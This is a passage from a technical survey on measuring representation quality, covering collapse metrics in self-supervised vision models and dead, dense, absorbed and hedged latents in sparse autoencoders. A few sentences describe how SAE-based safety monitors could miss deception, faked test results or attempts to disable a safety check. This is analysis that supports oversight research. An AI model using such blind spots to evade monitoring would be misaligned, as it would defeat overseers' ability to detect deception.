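A projector helps by changing which layer collapses. Without one, dimensional collapse affected the 2,048-component representation that users keep, but with one it occurred mostly in the embedding, which they discard. Jing and colleagues also tried their own method, DirectCLR, which has no projector and applies the loss to only part of the representation. The other components still learn because the encoder's last block passes a hidden layer directly to them.

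| Training method | Accuracy of a linear layer on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| SimCLR without a projector | 51.5% |
| SimCLR with a linear projector | 61.1% |
| DirectCLR | 62.7% |
| SimCLR with a two-layer nonlinear projector | 66.5% |

The nonlinear projector gives the best result, but Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain it. A model with a collapsed embedding can still have a good representation, which matters to anyone checking the model.

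### Counting the directions in use

Counting the singular values above zero is a fragile way to measure dimensional collapse, because rounding errors alone can change the count. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, use a smoother measure, effective rank. They put the embeddings of many images into a matrix, one row per image, and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Then they divide each one by the total and take the exponential of the entropy:

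effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

Singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give shares of one quarter each, an entropy of ln 4 and an effective rank of 4. Values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give one share of 0.77 and three of 0.077, so the entropy is 0.79 and the effective rank is about 2.2. For centred data, the singular values of the covariance matrix are proportional to the squares of the embedding matrix's singular values, and applying the same formula to 100, 1, 1 and 1 gives about 1.2. Papers differ in which matrix they use, so their effective ranks aren't always comparable.

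An embedding's rank should matter for downstream tasks because a linear layer can't add independent directions. If the embedding has too few, no linear layer on top can separate many classes. Garrido and colleagues tested this on 110 models from five methods and on 11 datasets. Within a method, higher effective rank usually went with higher accuracy. When they used effective rank to choose training settings, the chosen models were on average less than half a percentage point worse on ImageNet than models chosen with labels. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient, note that some degenerate solutions have full rank, and warn against using rank to compare different methods.

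Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, found that effective rank worked badly for I-JEPA, a method that predicts the representation of hidden parts of an image. Rank rose early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. They proposed a measure that treats the altered versions of each image as a group, compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and takes the effective rank of the result. Directions that vary randomly between versions of the same image therefore count for little.

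Across I-JEPA models trained with a grid of settings, RankMe correctly ordered about 79 percent of model pairs by accuracy, and LiDAR about 91 percent. The model RankMe ranked highest had an accuracy of 56.8 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for LiDAR's and 70.6 percent for the best model. But much of this gain came from measuring on altered images, since RankMe ranked the same model highest as LiDAR did when computed on those images. When Thilak and colleagues varied all settings at random, LiDAR and the original RankMe performed almost equally well.

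The largest comparison gives less reason to rely on any single measure. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) evaluated seven such measures on 260 vision models. The most reliable was an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring points, but the reliability of every measure depended on the model's architecture and training objective. Another measure, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, seemed to predict accuracy with a linear classifier but not with one based on nearest neighbours, because it mostly predicted how well their method of fitting the linear classifier would work.

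### High rank without information

Suppose a set of photos is half cats and half dogs, and an encoder outputs four numbers, or components, for each photo. An "animal" component is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A "noise" component is +1 or −1 depending on a faint random watermark that both views of a photo share. Each noise component uses a different watermark.

| Code | Similarity loss | Effective rank | Information about the animal |
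|---|---|---|---|
| The same four numbers for every photo | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| The animal component, repeated four times | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| One animal component and three noise components | 0 | about 4 | 1 bit |
| Four noise components | 0 | about 4 | 0 bits |

The constant code has a rank of 1 because RankMe doesn't subtract the mean. The code with only the animal component has the same rank, even though it has the most useful information per component. Adding three noise components to it quadruples the rank without adding any information about the animal. LiDAR would discount noise that differed between views of a photo, but this noise is the same in both views, so LiDAR would count it as a real difference between photos.

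Effective rank can also fall without any loss of information. Multiplying one component of a four-component code by ten can lower it from 4 to 2.2, and dividing that component by ten restores the original code exactly. Thilak and colleagues point out that a simple linear map can give the spectrum almost any shape.

### Prescribing the distribution of the embeddings

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the predictor, teacher and stop-gradient with a single target distribution for the embeddings, an isotropic Gaussian, which is a bell curve with the same variance in every direction. Their regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto many random directions and tests whether each set of projections follows a standard bell curve. If every possible projection does, the embeddings must follow the target distribution. The loss is a weighted sum of SIGReg and the distance between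 views.

With this method, about 50 architectures reached 91.5 to 95 percent accuracy on a ten-class version of ImageNet without special adjustments, and a large model reached 79 percent on the full benchmark. The training loss also had a rank correlation of about 85 percent with accuracy across training configurations, so Balestriero and LeCun propose using the loss to select models without labels.

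LeJEPA's theorem on the Gaussian concerns the worst case over unknown tasks. For linear classifiers, it compares two codes with the same features and total variance, and shows that the one with unequal variances does worse on at least one task. Because the comparison holds the features fixed, it can't show that they are the right ones. If the four noise components in the cat and dog example followed standard bell curves, that code would meet LeJEPA's target exactly, have no distance between views and still contain nothing about the animal. The average KL from the previous section is the sum of the mutual information and the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. *Var-JEPA* (2026) points out that SIGReg addresses the mismatch.

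The guarantee against collapse is also weaker for finite batches. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, optimised batches of 256 embeddings to pass the test while confining them to a subspace. With 64 dimensions available, every batch confined to 48 of them passed, as did 90 percent of those confined to 32. Testing more directions didn't help, but with batches of 1,024 the test detected confinement to 48 dimensions. Larger batches help because confining embeddings to r of d dimensions makes their variance differ between random directions, and sampling error can mask those differences. The variance of these differences is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), or 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. Sampling error contributes 2/256, or 0.008, in a batch of 256, but only 0.002 in a batch of 1,024.

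These batches were adversarial, but Das and Chaudhari also measured a trained LeJEPA encoder. Its participation ratio, another count of the directions in use, was 40 out of 64 at the end of training, which is below the target but not close to collapse. They argue that the target itself, an isotropic Gaussian, is wrong because it doesn't allow an embedding's length to depend on its direction, while the similarity term favours shorter embeddings for ambiguous images. Their own regulariser, PolarReg, sets separate targets for length and direction. A large model trained with it for 100 epochs reached 77.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 75.6 percent for both LeJEPA and another successor, VISReg. They prove that meeting PolarReg's target keeps the variance in every direction close to 1, but this again guarantees only the embeddings' spread, not their content.

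Even a sound regulariser can fail if its gradient is too weak to offset the similarity term's pull towards collapse. This happened in one run in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, where effective rank stayed low despite SIGReg. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) describes skipping the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training because, in the team's experience, it let the representation collapse before SIGReg took effect.

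The most direct test of these signals is *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026). Kakati trained small LeJEPA encoders on synthetic images generated from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy, and fitted linear readouts of those numbers at each saved checkpoint. Kakati scored the readouts by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean. In nine of ten runs, explained variance rose and then dropped sharply without returning to its peak, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising.

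Nearly every decline affected the same combination of the three numbers, and other combinations stayed readable. Eight of eleven label-free signals looked better in the declining runs than in the other runs. The checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe always came at or after the start of the decline, and choosing it lowered explained variance by a median of 0.21. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes flagged at most 9 of 26 declines in time.

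This doesn't contradict the 85 percent correlation in *LeJEPA*, which compares different training configurations, whereas Kakati followed single runs over time. The setting was also artificial, and it used small encoders and a reduced version of the training recipe. When Kakati raised SIGReg's weight to the recommended value, only three of ten runs declined, and none did when the two views had partly different shapes. Nonlinear readouts showed the same drop, but some other readout might still recover the lost numbers. The experiment shows that an encoder can lose something it had already learned while its training loss falls and its rank rises. Kakati could detect this only because he knew what had generated the images.

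### When one use improves and another gets worse

*DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar split at a much larger scale, in a vision model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on about 1.7 billion selected web images and some public datasets. The model produces one vector for the whole image and one for each 16-by-16-pixel patch. During long training, its accuracy at classifying whole images kept improving. But its performance at segmentation, which means labelling each region of an image, declined after about 200,000 training steps and eventually fell below its early level.

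The patch vectors had become less specific to their location. At 200,000 steps, the vector for a patch resembled those of nearby and related patches. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled many unrelated ones, and patch vectors were growing more similar to the vector for the whole image. The evidence is a set of similarity maps and doesn't include a measured fall in rank, so it shows a loss of local detail but not necessarily dimensional collapse. The usual ImageNet test would not have revealed this loss, even though it uses labels.

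The team's repair, Gram anchoring, uses the matrix of similarities between all pairs of patches in an image. If X holds the current model's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and Y holds those of an earlier checkpoint, the added loss is

‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²

The added term lets the vectors change as long as their similarities to one another stay close to those from an earlier checkpoint. The team added it after a million steps, and segmentation improved substantially within another 10,000. Using a checkpoint from 100,000 or 200,000 steps as the reference worked about equally well, but using one from a million steps made the results worse. The method therefore depends on knowing which earlier checkpoint was good, which the team learned from labelled segmentation tests.

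Gram anchoring constrains the similarities between patches within a single image. It doesn't ensure that a patch showing a dog's ear gets a similar vector in a different view of the dog, or that a patch vector retains the colours of its pixels. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tests these two properties separately. In a medium-sized model, one version of anchoring made it much easier to match patches across views but had mixed effects on how well the vectors retained appearance. In a larger model, it helped the deeper layers retain appearance but didn't consistently improve matching.

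## Dead and dense latents in sparse autoencoders

Effective rank counts the directions that an image code uses. A similar check exists for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers train to break another model's activations into readable parts. It plots how often each latent fires, meaning how often its value is above zero. A latent that never fires provides no information, and one that fires on half of all text looks suspicious. The plot reveals faults, but some latents that look suspicious are informative, and some that fire at ordinary rates are misleading.

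### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) justifies using SAEs with two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more features than this space has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions.

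A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) put 16,384 directions into such a space, and each direction's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour averaged only about 0.15 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical). Features with nearly perpendicular directions can share the space as long as few are active at once, because each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. But each component of the activation is then shared by many features, so reading the components one by one explains little.

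An SAE tries to recover the feature directions. It turns an activation x into a longer list of latents f, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a fixed offset. In the original design, training minimises

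‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ, which favours codes with few active latents. Either the directions must have a fixed length or the penalty must account for their length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent's value and doubling every direction's length.

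Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch, so some activations can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE learns to reconstruct each activation from only the first 128 latents, only the first 512, and so on, which encourages it to put general concepts in the early latents.

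Without a sparsity requirement, an SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them. One such SAE has two latents for each coordinate of the activation, one equal to the coordinate's positive part and one to its negative part, with decoder directions that point in the positive and negative directions along that coordinate. The activation (3, −2) gets the code (3, 0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, −1) = (3, −2). For 768 coordinates, this takes 1,536 latents. The code keeps all the information in the activation, so it hasn't collapsed, but it is only the original list of numbers with the positive and negative values separated.

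The L1 penalty discourages this solution. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and is spread evenly over 100 coordinates, with 0.1 in each. The sign-splitting code represents the feature with 100 latents whose values sum to 10, while a single latent dedicated to the feature can represent it with a value of 1.

Sparsity can't guarantee a useful code either. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation, and so reconstruct each one with a single active latent. This code would have the best possible error and sparsity but no structure.

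### How latents die and stay dead

Take one latent with encoder weights w and bias b. Its value before the ReLU is z = w·x + b, and its final value is f = max(0, z). By the chain rule, the gradient that would change its weights is

∂loss/∂w = (∂loss/∂f) × (∂f/∂z) × x

If z is −3, a small change in w might move it to −2.99, but f is still zero. The middle factor is therefore zero, however much the reconstruction would improve if the latent fired. The gradient for the bias is also zero because it contains the same factor, and the gradient for the latent's decoder direction is zero because it is proportional to f. The L1 penalty acts only through f, so it adds no gradient either. If z is negative for every input, no training example changes any of the latent's own weights.

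In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead with a positive z, if k other latents always have larger values.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that many latents are dead before training begins. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose random starting weight on that coordinate is −0.01 gets a contribution of about −10 on every input and never fires, while one with a weight of +0.01 gets about +10 and fires on every input.

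The number of latents that start out dead depends on γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the size of the variation around it. In a test on 100,000 samples, the predicted share of latents whose z is always negative is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about 0.001 percent when γ is 1 and 39 percent when γ is 15. It can't exceed half, but competition in a TopK SAE can leave many more latents dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two kinds of death. With the same SAE settings, almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, while 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

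Dead latents can revive when other parts of the SAE change. Competing latents may shrink, or the SAE may learn to subtract the mean before encoding. When the mean is large, the SAE learns to subtract it so slowly that 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after two million training steps on artificial data.

### Counting and reviving them

In practice, researchers call a latent dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of fixed size. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens (the words and word pieces a language model reads) for their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

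| Latents | Share dead | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

All three had an explained variance of at least 0.65, so an SAE can reconstruct activations reasonably well even when most of its latents are dead. The largest SAE still had the most live latents, so the dead ones mainly wasted computing power and capacity for further features. Gao and colleagues used the same 10-million-token window and found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead without countermeasures. With two countermeasures, only 7 percent were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE they trained on GPT-4.

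One of the two methods was an auxiliary loss that trains a group of dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct the part of the activation that the SAE missed. This loss has a small weight in the total loss and adds about 10 percent to the compute. The other method was to start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced an older method, resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled their comparison SAEs four times, and these also had few dead latents.

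The auxiliary loss still works well in recent SAEs. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, it reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. But Simon and colleagues note that the auxiliary loss also passes through the ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a latent whose z is negative. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, it lowered the share of dead latents from about 75 to 25 percent. Starting the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations kept that share near zero.

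Simon and colleagues also checked whether the extra live latents were useful. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192. However, another preprocessing step, which rescales each activation, lowered the share of dead latents to about 20 percent but captured fewer concepts than no preprocessing. Reducing dead latents therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE captures more concepts, much as a higher KL didn't guarantee an informative code in a variational autoencoder.

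Dead latents may be a largely solved problem for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without any on every language model they tried. How a dead latent is defined is still a concern for anyone monitoring rare behaviour. A latent that fires on average once in 50 million tokens has an 82 percent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. It would probably count as dead, and resampling would overwrite it, even if it responds to something important such as attempts to disable a safety check.

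In *SynthSAEBench*, many latents that looked dead still fired occasionally, but they weren't worth keeping. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the benchmark's artificial activations from known features, so they could check what each latent had learned. These rarely firing latents were especially common when only about 15 latents could be active per sample. They can't have been good detectors of rare features, because even the rarest feature was designed to occur about once in 2,000 samples, far more often than these latents fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled in poor local minima. In a language model, nobody knows how rare the rarest feature is, so a latent that fires this rarely could be either a poor detector or a good detector of a very rare feature.

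If a feature has no live latent, a monitor can't track it directly. The feature's part of the activation ends up in the reconstruction error or mixed into other latents. Templeton and colleagues measured how often a concept is present when its latent fires. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doesn't measure how likely an SAE is to have found an important feature.

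### Are dense latents artefacts?

Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. Many have suspected that dense latents are by-products of training, and Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith proposed a way to remove them from JumpReLU SAEs. Simon and colleagues' offset is one possible cause, since a latent that points along the mean activation fires on every token from the start.

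Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

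They also found that dense latents tend to come in antipodal pairs. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are both nearly opposite to theirs. This is the sign-splitting code again, restricted to a few directions. Because a latent can't be negative, an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens, each latent in the pair fires about half the time.

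Frequent firing doesn't imply a lack of information. Whether a latent fires can convey up to 1 bit per token if it fires half the time, but at most 0.011 bits if it fires on one token in 1,000. Sun and colleagues assigned some dense latents to six groups, according to what they track:

| What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Position in a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start |
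| The current topic | Pushing activations along the direction moves the generated text towards that topic |
| Confidence in the next token | Removing the direction of some of these latents changes the entropy of the model's predictions |
| First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that a latent most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | The part of speech predicts fairly well whether the latent fires |
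| The direction of greatest variation | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

The last group describes a latent's geometry more than its function, and together the groups cover less than half of the dense latents. But in the experiments on topic and confidence, changing the model's internal state affected its output, which is better evidence than a correlation.

The removal experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but not that each one represents a concept. They could instead come from a large constant offset, since removing the offset would also remove the latents it causes. Sun and colleagues found some dense latents whose directions line up with the SAE's own fixed offset, which fits that explanation. But the offset can't easily explain all of them, because Sun and colleagues also found antipodal pairs in GPT-2, where Simon and colleagues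 measured only a small mean. The control experiment matched the number of latents removed, but not necessarily how much of the activations' variation they accounted for.

The individual latents in a dense subspace may not be meaningful, even if the subspace is. Sparsity does little to determine the directions of latents that are nearly always active together, so an SAE may mix two dense signals and still reconstruct both. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

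A monitor that discards the topic latents would lose a signal about the current topic, but one that gives them a fixed label would misread that signal. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions, an AI judge compared the new text with earlier passages on which each latent had fired. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

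### Latents that look healthy and mislead

A latent can fire at a reasonable rate, on examples that fit its label, and still miss cases it should catch. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught, was 0.81. But it did not fire on the token "short", although the model could spell the word.

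A separate latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues deleted the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, the latent no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They call this feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature takes over part of a more general feature, whose latent then doesn't fire.

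The sparsity penalty favours absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + t, where s means "starts with S", t is the rest of the word's meaning, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. Two separate latents, each with a value of 1, give a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along s + t reconstructs the activation just as exactly with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Better optimisation won't remove the more misleading code, because that code has the lower loss.

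The frequency plot wouldn't reveal this. If 5 percent of tokens start with S and one token in 10,000 is "short", the missing cases lower the latent's firing rate from 5 to 4.99 percent. Chanin and colleagues found the gap with a probe, a simple classifier they trained on labelled first letters. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was worse in larger and sparser SAEs.

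Absorption could seriously impair a monitor that relies on a "deception" latent. If the SAE also has a latent for faked test results, which are always deceptive, the general latent may not activate in those cases. The monitor would then miss the deception because it reads only one of the latents that carry this information. The code as a whole still contains the information, so this isn't a collapse. Reading both latents would help, but someone has to know that the second one exists, and labels for deception are much harder to get than labels for first letters.

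Using a smaller SAE reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent for two features. Feature A occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs and with feature B in 10 percent, and B never occurs alone. If the same direction serves as encoder and decoder, a latent that points exactly along A gives an average squared error of 0.100, all from the missing B. A latent that points along 0.96A + 0.29B lowers the error to 0.070, but the SAE then adds some of B to every reconstruction of A, even when B is absent.

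The reconstruction error causes hedging, and a stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove it in this example. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one can acquire a negative component of the other. For example, a small SAE might have a latent for threats but none for formal language. If it was trained on text in which threats are usually informal, the threat latent might respond more weakly to a formally worded threat, and a monitor with a fixed threshold could miss it.

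To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added one latent to an SAE that had 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most had tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links, which suggests that it had contained part of the missing feature. They measured some hedging in every SAE they tested, the largest of which had 65,536 latents, and much more in those with 4,096 or fewer.

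Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the more specific ones. But those early latents form a very small SAE, so they hedge more. Giving the smaller groups of latents less weight in the loss improved most scores in tests on Gemma 2 2B, but did not eliminate absorption or hedging.

On *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is a direction by construction, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while probes trained with labels averaged 0.97. Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, each time choosing the direction that best fits what remains of the activation. They never had dead latents and had the highest explained variance of all the designs, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between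 the same features by packing them into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose and their match to the true features got worse.

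## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

A good SAE score may depend very little on what the SAE has learned. Researchers can check this with a null test, in which they remove the learning from one part of the system, for example by fixing that part at random values, and recompute the score. If the score is evidence of learning, it should fall. Similarly, if students who skipped a course get the same exam marks as those who attended, the marks aren't evidence that the course taught anything, although it may have taught things the exam didn't cover.

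In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left parts of the SAE untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomized the language model to which the SAE was applied, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

### Artificial data with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether an SAE that reconstructs its inputs well has found the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. Each SAE matched the data in size and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

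In the simpler version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

In the more realistic version, the most common features occurred about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

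The recovered features were almost all common ones, which helps explain the good reconstruction. With these frequencies, an SAE that has directions for only the most common 8 percent of features still covers about 55 percent of all feature occurrences. Good reconstruction is therefore little reassurance to someone monitoring for rare behaviour, since the missing features are the rare ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, ranking the designs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by recovery. Explained variance ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, while the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.31 to 0.64. Explained variance can therefore be a fair guide to which SAE is better, even if its absolute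 value is misleading. The order itself is less certain, because Matryoshka SAEs came last here but recovered the features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two teams measured recovery differently, and their training settings may also have differed.

### Freezing parts of a dictionary

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested four of them on SAEs with 73,728 latents, which they trained on 500 million tokens using activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They built three baselines by restricting either the encoder, which determines when latents fire, or the decoder, which holds their directions:

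- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.

Explained variance was one of the four scores. To score interpretability, one copy of a language model described a latent based on the passages that activated it most. Another copy then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent, half of which did. For sparse probing, the team picked the latent that best separated labelled examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and fitted a classifier to it.

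The causal editing test measures how well replacing latents changes one fact without changing others. For example, it replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

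The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

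The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder baseline, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder baseline, though the main text gives its interpretability as 0.88. Taking the best of several baselines for each score makes random SAEs look more capable than any one of them was.

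An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it leaves both the target fact and the other facts unchanged. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and probed at chance level, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully frozen SAEs scored about 0.49 and the trained ones 0.51, so probably none of them edited much. Trained SAEs clearly edited facts in only one of the three settings, layer 12, and freezing the decoder there removed most of the effect.

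### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The claims about interpretability and causal editing therefore depend on whether the soft-frozen decoder counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it nearly does. They calculate that the chance that any of its directions could reach a given feature's direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵.

That calculation concerns an exact match, and a partial match may be enough. If r is a latent's random starting direction, its final direction can be

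d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to r. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, d also has length 1. Training chooses u, so the learned component can have a length of 0.6. If a feature happens to be perpendicular to r, u can be that feature, and d then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. In a fully random dictionary of 73,728 directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, the closest direction to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

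Ordinary training also moves the directions only a little at first. After a tenth of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and many of its directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs improve mostly through small adjustments to random directions. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have more in common with a normal SAE early in training than with a random SAE.

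They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned component can be no longer than 0.31, but the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They conclude that the score is surprisingly insensitive to the constraint. Comparison with a fully frozen decoder suggests another reading, that a small amount of learning produces most of the gain. Starting from the same kind of random directions, the fully frozen SAE scored 0.56 and the fully trained one 0.72, so a learned component of at most 0.31 closed about three quarters of the gap. That fraction is rough because the runs varied by several hundredths.

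The interpretability score measures when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. The encoder still learns in both decoder baselines, so the relevant null test for this score is the frozen encoder. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, on a task where guessing gives 0.5, so the score does fall when the firing patterns are random.

The probing result is more robust. A frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the trained SAE, and letting its directions move a little didn't help. Even the frozen encoder reached 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is due to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses labels to pick the best one. The frozen decoder in the table still contains some information about the model, though, because its encoder was trained and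 its random directions were drawn with the same covariance as real activations. With uniformly random directions, it scored 0.67.

The gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline also varies between settings. For single-latent probing, it ranged from 0.002 to 0.077 across two designs and three model layers. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the lack of a significant result in the remaining comparisons doesn't establish that there is no difference.

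A probing accuracy of 0.7 is weak evidence of learning because a dictionary with random directions can reach it too. The same is probably true of moderate explained variance. These results don't support the broader claim that SAEs don't beat random baselines, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each score separately.

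### SAEs on untrained language models

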